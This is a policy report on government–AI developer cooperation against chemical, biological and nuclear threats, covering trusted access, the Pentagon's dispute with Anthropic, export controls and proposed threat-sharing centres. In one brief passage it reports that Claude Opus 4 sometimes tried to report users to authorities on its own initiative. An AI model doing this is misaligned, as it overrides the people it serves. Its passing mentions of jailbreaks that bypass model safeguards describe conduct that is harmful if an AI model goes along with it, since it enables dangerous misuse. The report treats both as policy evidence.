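Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate biodefence work. This may have happened to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to allow uses that suited the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Developers usually solve this problem with trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

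OpenAI launched its Rosalind Biodefense programme on 29 May 2026. The programme is built around GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two ways to get it:

- **Sponsored access** is for teams that build defensive tools, such as systems for spotting outbreaks or modelling epidemics. OpenAI pays for their use of the model and helps them launch the tool.
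- **Government access** is for selected US agencies and allied partners with an approved public health or biodefence mission.

Universities, nonprofits, small and medium-sized companies and government-affiliated teams in any country can apply for sponsorship through OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program. Applicants state who will do the work, what it will cost and how they will share the results. The form also has sections on biosecurity and on control of access to the model. OpenAI favours projects with a clear plan to distribute their results widely. Wide distribution suits a model of how influenza spreads, but a team studying how a pathogen might evade treatment could have good reasons to withhold some findings.

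The first partners include the Livermore laboratory, which is studying whether the model can help its scientists choose promising treatments and vaccines to test. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to speed up the screening of altered enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which supports vaccine development, also has access. OpenAI announced these projects at an early stage, so they show only what the agencies hope to gain.

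OpenAI decides who qualifies, and neither page promises a minimum period of access. Before building an outbreak warning system on the free service, an agency should therefore ask for several months' notice of any withdrawal and the right to keep using one fixed version of the model, since a replacement might refuse different questions.

Britain has planned something larger. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will start with the early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the contributions:

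| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its best relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | Its biological AI models and expertise |

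Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' £200 million is in credits, not cash. The lab cannot use credits to pay virologists or buy equipment, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. They are still worth having if the lab's scientists would otherwise have bought the same computing. Stan adds that the government has not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how many years its own £100 million must last.

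The lab's first tasks do not include judging whether the companies' models are dangerous. Keeping that job at UK AISI is sensible, because the lab will rely on the companies for much of its computing. But the separation is incomplete, because the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helps UK AISI assess frontier models and also belongs to the wider biosecurity initiative around the new lab. Its managers should make sure that scientists who depend on a company's computing credits do not assess that company's models.

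### Selling to the agencies that judge the risks

Developers also sell to defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) announced the contracts but gave few details. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) disclosed more in September 2026, after the news site sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

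Under all four contracts, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, which they can use when they develop and release their technology. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what future models may do. They also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, and in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The stated aim of the forecasting is to keep the Pentagon from being surprised by dangers in the next generation of models. Forecasting what a coming model could do in biology would fit that aim.

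Critics see a conflict of interest. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress dangers that serve the companies, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf wants independent assessors to do this work. Commercial incentives might lead a company to exaggerate a danger that its own product could help the customer counter, and to play down one that would delay a release.

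The customer's interests can also conflict with safety. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the documents were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such term. People who test models for weapons risks also ask for models that rarely refuse, but they need them only briefly and under close control. A military customer would use such a model every day, and many more people could misuse or steal it.

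Mutual dependence is another concern. An agency that uses a model for its daily work may hesitate to report that the model is dangerous, and a company may hesitate to upset a large customer. Anthropic told the district court that a full ban on federal and defence business could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, which is far more than any testing agreement is worth.

Closer ties also put secrets at risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that every company or cloud service connected to the weapons laboratories gives spies another way in. The laboratories keep classified weapons work on isolated networks, but they often train AI and prepare data in less protected places. An intruder looking for a company's trade secrets there might also learn something about nuclear work, or might lead the government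 to think that a foreign state was probing its nuclear systems.

Supporters reply that the companies and agencies have knowledge nobody else can supply. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* argues that such partnerships combine the strengths of industry and government. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but its nuclear classifier is a fair example of that combination. Companies and agencies can also work together without exposing everything to each other. The district court found, for example, that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude on the department's own systems. CSIS also supports the laboratory partnerships, provided that security is part of their design.

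Khlaaf's objection is strongest against forecasts that nobody checks. An agency could ask each developer to forecast, with probabilities, how its next model will score on a named test, and then compare the forecast with the result. After a few models, the agency would know which companies habitually exaggerate or understate their models' scores. Independent scientists could run the test, so the company would contribute its knowledge of unreleased models without scoring them itself.

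### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the terms of sale. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

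The dates up to August come from the district court's order. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the September ruling, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) gives the date of the appeal that followed.

- **9 January 2026:** defence secretary Pete Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts
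- **24 February:** Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, which expired at 5 p.m. on 27 February
- **26 February:** Anthropic's public refusal
- **27 February:** President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth's announcement that the company was a supply-chain risk
- **3 March:** the Pentagon's formal designation
- **9 March:** Anthropic's lawsuit
- **26 March:** the district court's preliminary injunction against all these measures
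- **27 August:** the district court's ruling that they were unlawful
- **25 September:** an appeals court ruling for the Pentagon, under a different law
- **13 October:** Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case

The Pentagon's case rested largely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain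 Risk*.

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It denied ever objecting to a particular military operation and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

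The district court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "I think we are very close here." That email is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. But the appeals court majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). One of the three judges dissented, and Morse expects the full court to take up the case.

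The evidence for sabotage looks thin, but the Pentagon also had a more ordinary objection to letting a supplier limit lawful military decisions. Even the district court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier for that reason. The damage to CBRN work came from extending a disagreement about military contracts to the whole government.

### What the break did to weapons and biodefence work

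Within days of Trump's order, the NNSA told its teams to "pause" NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models. It also sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The court did not record whether the orders covered the nuclear classifier. Anthropic could have kept running the classifier on its own servers, but without the NNSA it would have had nobody to check new labels or update the warning signs.

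On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an injunction barring the agencies in the lawsuit from carrying out Trump's order. The Energy Department published the court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* on its website. The injunction allowed agencies to resume work with Anthropic but did not require them to. Little is public about whether the NNSA resumed work.

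Offices in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March, but CAISI kept working with the company and had renegotiated their testing agreement by 5 May. One possible reason is that testing models for dangers is easier to defend than buying them. It also helped that the government wanted access to Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model in April, and according to news reports cited by the court, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it.

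Biodefence agencies lost access to Claude because of a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The health department, which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, announced that it would disable Claude for its staff. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's weapons specialists are probably still affected, because they work for the Pentagon, and the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude off its systems.

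Hegseth's first announcement could have done more harm, because it barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon Web Services, whose classified cloud the NNSA had used to test Claude, is a large defence supplier. So is Deloitte, which helped develop Anthropic's virology tests. The Justice Department later told the court that the designation was much narrower and left contractors free to use Claude for other federal work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. Partners could not have known this when Hegseth posted the announcement in February.

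The dispute also left Anthropic in an awkward position with Michael, who called it a "hostile party" and is now building the system through which developers are supposed to warn the government about jailbreaks and security breaches. Anthropic would have to send its most damaging findings to an official who has already used the company's conduct in negotiations as evidence against it.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

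On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter placing its two most advanced models under export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. In late June the government allowed it to restore access for selected trusted partners. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

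The government cited national security, and officials worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse advanced models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Hersman reports that Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work across many subjects. Both accounts could be true, because even a narrow jailbreak can threaten national security if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous enough.

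The way the decision was made is harder to defend than the concern behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the government and the company made up the rules as they went along. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

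Little is publicly known about CBRN testing during these weeks. As written, the letter did not stop American citizens at the NNSA or CAISI from testing the models inside the United States, but they might have lost the help of foreign engineers at Anthropic who knew the models best. Anthropic would have needed a licence for UK AISI to test the models, so a developer cannot assume that a British partner will be available when relations with Washington break down.

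The new British lab faces the same risk. Much of its promised support is access to American models, and an order like Lutnick's could interrupt that access overnight, perhaps during an outbreak. The British government could ask Washington in advance for a standing licence for named biodefence staff. It could also require the lab to keep an open-weight model it can run on its own computers, even if that model is less capable.

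The most troubling fact for developers may be that CAISI belongs to the department that issued the letter. Whether or not a CAISI test influenced the decision, a company that shows CAISI a serious weakness now has to consider that the secretary could use the finding to take its product off the market. Sometimes he should, as when a model reliably helps users make a pandemic pathogen, and then it should come offline the same day. But as with the government's request to pause cryptography work, officials should say in advance what sort of finding would lead them to remove a product.

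### The rule on ending contracts

NSPM-11, which Trump signed a week before the June letter, turned part of the dispute with Anthropic into a general policy. Under section 2, no company may have the ability to disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which American forces depend. Michael expressed very similar fears in his memo. Under section 3(b), the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. The rule also covers subcontracts.

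An agency head can make an exception for up to one year if the relationship is necessary for national security. The memorandum's examples include "test and evaluation arrangements" and "threat intelligence sharing", so officials evidently expected that the government might still need a company's help with safety after it stopped buying the company's products. The agency must add safeguards and closer oversight, and its head must personally report the exception in writing to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

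These exceptions would cover most of a developer's CBRN work under government contracts, but the developer could not count on getting or keeping one. Agencies may set up a process for granting exceptions but do not have to, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand one. It also does not specify whether an agency can renew an exception, although keeping a classifier up to date takes longer than a year. An agency head might also be reluctant to tell the White House that the agency is still working with a company the president has just attacked in public.

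The rule applies to contracts, so it probably doesn't cover a voluntary testing agreement under which the government buys nothing. That is a good reason to keep CBRN testing in such an agreement. The agreement would not protect the testing from another order like Trump's of 27 February, which told agencies to stop all use of a company's technology. It should state that testing a model for dangers to the public is not use of the company's product, so that officials who wanted to continue could argue that such an order didn't apply.

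### Making the safety work harder to cut

The testing agreement should be separate from any sales contract, with its own signatories and budget on both sides, and should state that it continues if a sale falls through. Company staff who negotiate contracts should not run it. The NNSA's "pause work" instruction covered NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models, so an agency should also list which projects are purchases and which are safety work. Otherwise, an official who has an afternoon to carry out a presidential order will probably stop every project involving the company.

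The two sides should agree on a minimum service that will continue even in a serious dispute. It might include urgent warnings in both directions, referrals of dangerous users, checks on existing safeguards, and access for laboratories responding to an outbreak. Warnings and referrals need no contract, so people can keep making them if they still know whom to call. The agency's lawyers can draft the request for an exception under NSPM-11 in advance, leaving only the date and the reasons to fill in.

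The developer and the agency should each name a technical contact and a deputy, with clearances where the work needs them, and keep them in post for at least a year. In early 2026 Amodei and Michael were negotiating by email while their organisations argued in public. During that dispute, a weapons scientist and a safety engineer who had already worked together for a year could have kept exchanging findings, as far as their orders allowed. Hersman suggests liaison assignments and staff exchanges between agencies.

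Hersman also wants firewalls to stop officials from using shared threat information for punitive regulation or law enforcement. A complete ban on such uses would go too far, but a narrower rule could let officials use a company's report to contain a danger, but not to fine the company or gain an advantage in a contract dispute. Any penalty would require a different office to investigate using evidence it had gathered itself.

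**Rehearsed crisis contacts.** Hersman recommends tabletop exercises that cover both daily work and emergencies. In one useful exercise, an agency would learn on a Friday evening that a jailbreak makes a public model give dangerous help in biology. The participants would have to reach someone at the company with the authority to act, decide how much evidence its cleared staff may see, and choose a response. They should start with the narrowest measure that would work:

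1. Block the subject for all users.
2. Turn off the feature that the jailbreak exploits.
3. Limit the model to vetted users.
4. Withdraw the model completely.

In June Anthropic withdrew its models completely, and the government let trusted partners back in only later. With a rehearsed plan, those partners might have kept their access throughout. The organisers should time each step and repeat the exercise after any change of staff, because the listed contacts may have left. They should also run it once with the company and the government already in a public dispute, because people are least likely to talk to each other then.

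## Gaps that assessments have found, and proposals to close them

Since 2024, several groups of researchers and former officials have asked whether the US government has the channels, staff and money to maintain relationships with AI developers. They disagree about remedies but describe many of the same gaps.

### The main assessments

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used a method from emergency planning. They described a plausible crisis, listed the ways the federal government could detect and respond to it, and looked for missing steps. In their biological scenario, a company publishes the weights of a powerful model because its executives trust the safeguards, though some of its scientists do not. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Officials might have heard about the scientists' doubts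 in time if they had regularly interviewed the company's employees.

Later assessments examined the government as it was. *Beyond Corporate Promises* (CSET, July 2025) listed inexpensive steps, most of which agencies could take with their existing powers. Egan and colleagues compared the government's plans with three abilities they thought it needed, which were noticing new AI risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. In May 2026, soon after Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *After Mythos*, in which Rosen and Covino set out a playbook of ten recommendations. Hersman published a detailed proposal for a new centre that July.

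Sherwood-Randall and colleagues took the broadest view, consulting scholars, officials and company leaders about the whole biological threat, from prevention to recovery. A group of Harvard law students helped them study possible laws. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote the much shorter *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) after a public meeting on AI in June, to add AI to its list of technologies that deserve government investment.

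| Gap | Who describes it | Remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| No standing secret channel for CBRN threats | Hersman; in more general terms Rosen and Covino, CSET and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | A fusion centre or a federal hub |
| Attention concentrated on cybersecurity | Hersman | A body that puts CBRN risks first |
| Voluntary and uneven access to models | Egan and colleagues, Rosen and Covino, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | Agreements on internal models; compulsory testing |
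| Too few cleared people | Hersman, Rosen and Covino | A reserve corps; staff exchanges |
| Thin government capacity | Egan and colleagues, Rosen and Covino, CSET, Wasil and colleagues | More money and experts; a legal basis for CAISI |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hersman cites three of the other assessments, so the assessments are not all independent. They also rely mostly on documents and expert judgement, not on measurements such as how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. Outsiders can also easily mistake a secret channel for a missing one. For example, the press did not report the CIA's briefings on Chinese AI until December 2026.

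### No standing channel for secret threat information

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants agencies to share biological threat information with developers, and developers to give agencies access to advanced models. Parts of this exchange exist, and CSET points to a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments, under which CAISI and the national laboratories worked on tests that use classified data to assess chemical and biological risks. But developers cannot learn from these tests who is trying to get a weapon.

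Hersman argues that no existing body has the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff to share this kind of information routinely. Occasional briefings are a poor substitute because they cover only the questions that seemed important at the time. Analysts who talk to a company every few weeks can notice that a group has changed its methods and ask whether anyone has seen the new method in conversations with a model.

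The government also has trouble passing warnings between its own offices. Wasil and colleagues imagine a junior official who receives a worrying report about a model but doesn't know whom to tell, or who tells a senior official who lacks the background to see why it matters. Egan and colleagues compare this danger to what happened before the 11 September 2001 attacks, when agencies held important pieces of intelligence but did not combine them. They add that strict need-to-know rules can make officials share too little.

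An early proposal for fixing this, from O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), was a clearinghouse for reports of AI capabilities that could be used for good or harm. A coordinator would receive evidence from whoever found the capability, pick out the important reports and send them to people who could prepare a defence. That would help with a dangerous finding about a model, but information would flow mainly from the finders to the defenders. A developer that wanted to know whether terrorists had tried something similar would need a second channel.

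### Attention concentrated on cybersecurity

Most of the arrangements introduced in 2026 deal with computer security. According to Horizon, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury the lead on an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which will work with AI companies and operators of essential services to find and confirm software weaknesses and decide which fixes to distribute first. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others that summer to discuss the voluntary framework for testing models' cyber capabilities.

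Starting with software flaws made sense, because Mythos Preview had just shown how well a model could find them. But a biological warning system cannot simply copy the clearinghouse. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer. If a model reveals a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous, a laboratory has to check whether the method would work, DNA suppliers may have to change their screening, and a vaccine could take months. The people who would do this work are in different agencies and need different clearances.

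Rosen and Covino warn that policymakers must look beyond Mythos and expect biological risks to follow, but their playbook mostly covers stolen models, software flaws and tracking AI agents, and mentions biosecurity only briefly. Hersman is the only one of these writers who makes CBRN weapons the centre's main focus.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The policy may stop someone from obtaining material after a model has helped them plan, but it does not give the model's developer new information about the threat.

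### Voluntary and uneven access to models

When Egan and colleagues wrote in November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to their main models, but the published documentation for Google's and xAI's latest models did not mention sharing information with the government. Google, xAI and Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major US developer now took part. This was slightly overstated, because Meta, which Egan and colleagues count among the five leading American developers, was not on the list.

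CAISI's agreements also may not give the government access to every model. According to Rosen and Covino, they appear to cover only models that a company plans to release publicly, which would exclude those it uses only internally. CAISI had tested some unreleased models by then, so the gap may be smaller than they feared. But the published count of unreleased models does not distinguish those about to be released from those a company plans to keep for internal use.

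Several incentives work against openness, and Egan and colleagues give an example of each:

- **Bad publicity.** Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the authorities. Later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models, whose developers had said less.
- **Legal risk.** A developer's lawyers reportedly advised it against working with the government on CBRN assessments, because the results could lead to lawsuits or regulation.
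- **Competition.** Google had promised in 2024 to report its models' capabilities publicly, but published only a brief account of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after it.

These cases show how voluntary promises can weaken without anyone openly breaking them, but not how common the problem is. The report about legal advice concerns a single unnamed company.

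Compulsory reports can also miss the most useful information. President Biden's 2023 order made developers report the results of safety tests, but Wasil and colleagues pointed out that a developer might not have had to report a dangerous capability that an engineer found by accident outside a formal test. They proposed regular interviews with employees and government auditors based inside the companies, like the nuclear inspectors at American power stations. The drawback is that auditors who attended meetings to hear about such discoveries would also hear many trade secrets.

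Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to require biological testing before release, monitoring for misuse and incident reporting. Companies that accept independent audits and thorough red-teaming would get benefits such as tax credits, some protection from liability and priority access to federal test facilities. Egan and colleagues would keep the voluntary system for now but have a compulsory one ready. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law whose section 705 lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The government used it for 17 industrial assessments between 2018 and 2024. Critics objected when Biden used it for AI, and the law's authorisation had lapsed when Egan and colleagues wrote.

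It seems wise to prepare the rules in advance, since officials who draft them in the week after an attack will probably ask for too much. The rules should specify what would trigger them. A clear trigger would be two leading developers refusing a CBRN test within a year. People would disagree about whether a vague one, such as "voluntary measures are failing", had been met.

### Too few people who can see the secrets

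Developers have few cleared staff, mainly because of clearance delays and citizenship rules. The government has many cleared officials, but few who understand frontier models. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

Rosen and Covino propose a reserve corps much like the one in the presidential memorandum of June 2026. They would add a rapid assessment council to call on the reserve's experts when an AI incident passes a defined level of severity. A reserve would suit an emergency better than daily work, because someone who visits twice a year will not know the latest models or the current threats.

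Egan and colleagues suggest borrowing people from federally funded research centres, which could be quicker than hiring. These independent organisations, of which there were 44 in late 2025, work for the government over many years and can see data that ordinary contractors cannot. One already runs a cybersecurity centre for the Commerce Department. But Wasil and colleagues are right that technical skill alone is not enough. A link for CBRN threats also needs people who can forecast capabilities and think through how an attacker would act.

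### The state of government capacity

CAISI had $11.0 million for the 2026 budget year, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The administration asked for $28.0 million for 2027, partly for tests of chemical and biological threats. Congress's explanation of the 2026 budget had allowed "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

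Even with the large increase requested, CAISI would have less than half of the $59.2 million a year that Egan and colleagues recommend, and a third of the $84 million that Rosen and Covino propose. UK AISI received about $88 million for the 2026 budget year, eight times CAISI's $11 million. If CAISI spent its whole budget on staff at the salaries OpenAI offered, it could employ 30 to 55 people and would have nothing left for computers.

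The increase is also uncertain. The House version of the 2027 budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, so any increase for CAISI would have to come from a smaller total. Congress has since relied on a stopgap funding bill. These bills usually hold programmes at the previous year's level, so CAISI probably started the 2027 budget year in October with about $11 million.

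The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center used to coordinate the intelligence agencies' work on weapons of mass destruction and foreign biological threats. In December 2025 the U.S. Congress (2025) passed a law that gave the director of national intelligence 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to close the centre and abolish its director's post. The amended statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*, gives the centre's duties to the director of national intelligence.

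The head of the whole intelligence community therefore still has the legal duty, along with many others. The amendment removed the sentence that made the centre's director the "principal coordinator" for the subject. Developers lost the most obvious named contact for biological intelligence just as the government was planning closer ties with AI companies.

The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office worked on detection, training and help for local authorities. In 2024 it also wrote the department's report to President Biden on AI and CBRN threats. Congress broke up the office in the department's 2026 funding law, enacted on 30 April. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* shows that three of its programmes went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, with a total of about $138 million for 2026, including $83.7 million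 for the largest, biological support.

Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects work on weapons of mass destruction to lose influence because a civil service coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary. Coyle also thinks some of the moves make sense. Customs officers already work at the borders where the radiation detectors are, and the emergency agency already runs much of the department's training. Most of the money and equipment have therefore survived, but developers may miss having a senior official whose only job was weapons of mass destruction.

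The White House's 2027 budget proposal lists a $40 million cut from this reorganisation, according to *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* (Alger, 2026). AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reports that the proposal also removes all funding for chemical security from one part of the department's cybersecurity agency, but includes new money for countering weapons of mass destruction.

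After these changes, a developer with a CBRN question would do better to start with CAISI or the NNSA than with Homeland Security, which CSET saw in July 2025 as the natural leader for AI emergencies.

### Three designs for a central link

Hersman would model an AI Threat Fusion Center on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information about terrorism from many US agencies and works under the director of national intelligence. Rosen and Covino would instead make the director's existing office the central point for information about AI risks. Egan and colleagues would put CAISI in charge of the government's work on those risks.

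| | AI Threat Fusion Center | Hub under the director of national intelligence | Stronger CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Secret threat sharing, joint analysis, classified model tests, crisis warnings | Combining intelligence with reports from industry and test results, then warning agencies and companies | Testing models, setting standards, advising other agencies |
| **Data from companies** | Suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about models | Risk reports collected through CAISI | Models, safeguards and test results |
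| **Firewalls** | No use for punitive regulation or law enforcement; no intelligence collection | None set out in the playbook | Terms of each company's agreement |
| **Cost** | No published estimate | No published estimate | $59.2 million or $84 million a year |
| **Speed** | Slowest if built from nothing; a small pilot could begin earlier | Fast to announce, slower to staff | Already working; money and legal standing depend on Congress |

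The designs overlap. Rosen and Covino want both the hub and a larger CAISI, because intelligence agencies are better at collecting secrets and CAISI is better at working with industry. Hersman wants CAISI involved in the new centre from the start. The main disagreement is over where secret information and company information should be combined, and how much control companies should have over what happens next.

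Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and trade secrets from the data companies share with the centre. Excluding the logs would protect innocent users, but if three companies reported similar questions, the centre might be unable to tell whether they came from one person.

DNA suppliers have the same problem with customers who split a dangerous order among several companies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends a shared database, run by a third party, that would not let suppliers see each other's orders. AI companies could try something similar. Once a reviewer had judged an account suspicious, the company would turn its email address or payment details into a code, using a secret key that all the companies shared. A match would show that two accounts probably belonged to the same person without revealing the person's name.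 An attacker who used different addresses and cards would avoid a match, and the codes would still need protection, because anyone with the key could test known addresses against them.

**Firewalls.** The centre Hersman proposes would pass on warnings in a crisis, so its ban on law enforcement use presumably needs an exception for urgent threats to life. The exception should require a senior official's written approval within a day and cover only the people involved in the threat.

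If the centre had forty staff at $300,000 each, both assumed figures, staffing would cost $12 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. Secure rooms and classified computers would add to that. Hersman hopes to share costs with the companies and to borrow staff from both sides. That would reduce the cost, but a centre that depends on donated staff and computing could find it awkward to give its donors bad news.

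The US government has set up an intelligence fusion centre quickly before. President George W. Bush announced the National Counterterrorism Center's predecessor in January 2003, and it opened that May. But its staff were officials who already had clearances and secure offices. A new AI centre would also need company staff, most of whom would first have to wait for clearances.

The hub looks like the quickest proposal to carry out, since the White House could designate it in a single memorandum and the director of national intelligence already chairs the Super Intelligence Force. But the director's office is shrinking. The law that closed its biosecurity centre also ordered a new staffing plan, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would abolish more of the office's positions, units and centres. The bill would also limit the National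 Counterterrorism Center's domestic activities, which suggests that some senators are uneasy about the body Hersman wants to copy.

A small, inexpensive pilot on biology would test the idea. The director's office could appoint a few analysts to brief cleared company staff every quarter, while CAISI continued to receive findings and run tests. If companies changed their safeguards because of the briefings, Congress would have a reason to fund a permanent centre; if not, the government would have avoided the expense of setting one up.

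### Objections to a central body

A centre that receives both secret intelligence and reports about what people ask chatbots would have considerable power. Hersman's plan to let companies help govern it reassures them, but large developers could influence assessments of their own products or make it hard for smaller rivals to join. Companies could reasonably help decide how the centre protects their data, but they should have no vote on its conclusions. Outsiders with security clearances should be able to examine both the data protections and the conclusions.

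**Mission creep.** After 2001, US states and cities set up dozens of local fusion centres to share information about terrorism, and many soon expanded into ordinary crime. A Senate subcommittee studied about a year of their reports and said in 2012 that it could find none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. Some of the reports had threatened civil liberties. An AI centre could develop the same problems if officials added fraud, drugs and protest to its work. Its founding document should limit it to a short list of weapons and require a new decision by Congress to add anything else.

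The National Counterterrorism Center has a better reputation but has also made mistakes. In December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit even though the government had several warnings about him, and a Senate committee found that the Center was not adequately organised for its job. Putting information in one place does not guarantee that anyone will connect it, so Hersman's advice to test the design in exercises matters.

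Companies might also complain about duplication. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among developers already covers CBRN threats, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). A developer with one alarming result might have to consider reporting to CAISI, the Pentagon's planned early-warning system, the Forum, state officials and the European AI Office before it reached the new centre. But none of these is publicly known to offer a regular secret exchange about weapons threats. That justifies the centre's intelligence work but not another reporting form, so agencies should accept one report and pass it on themselves.

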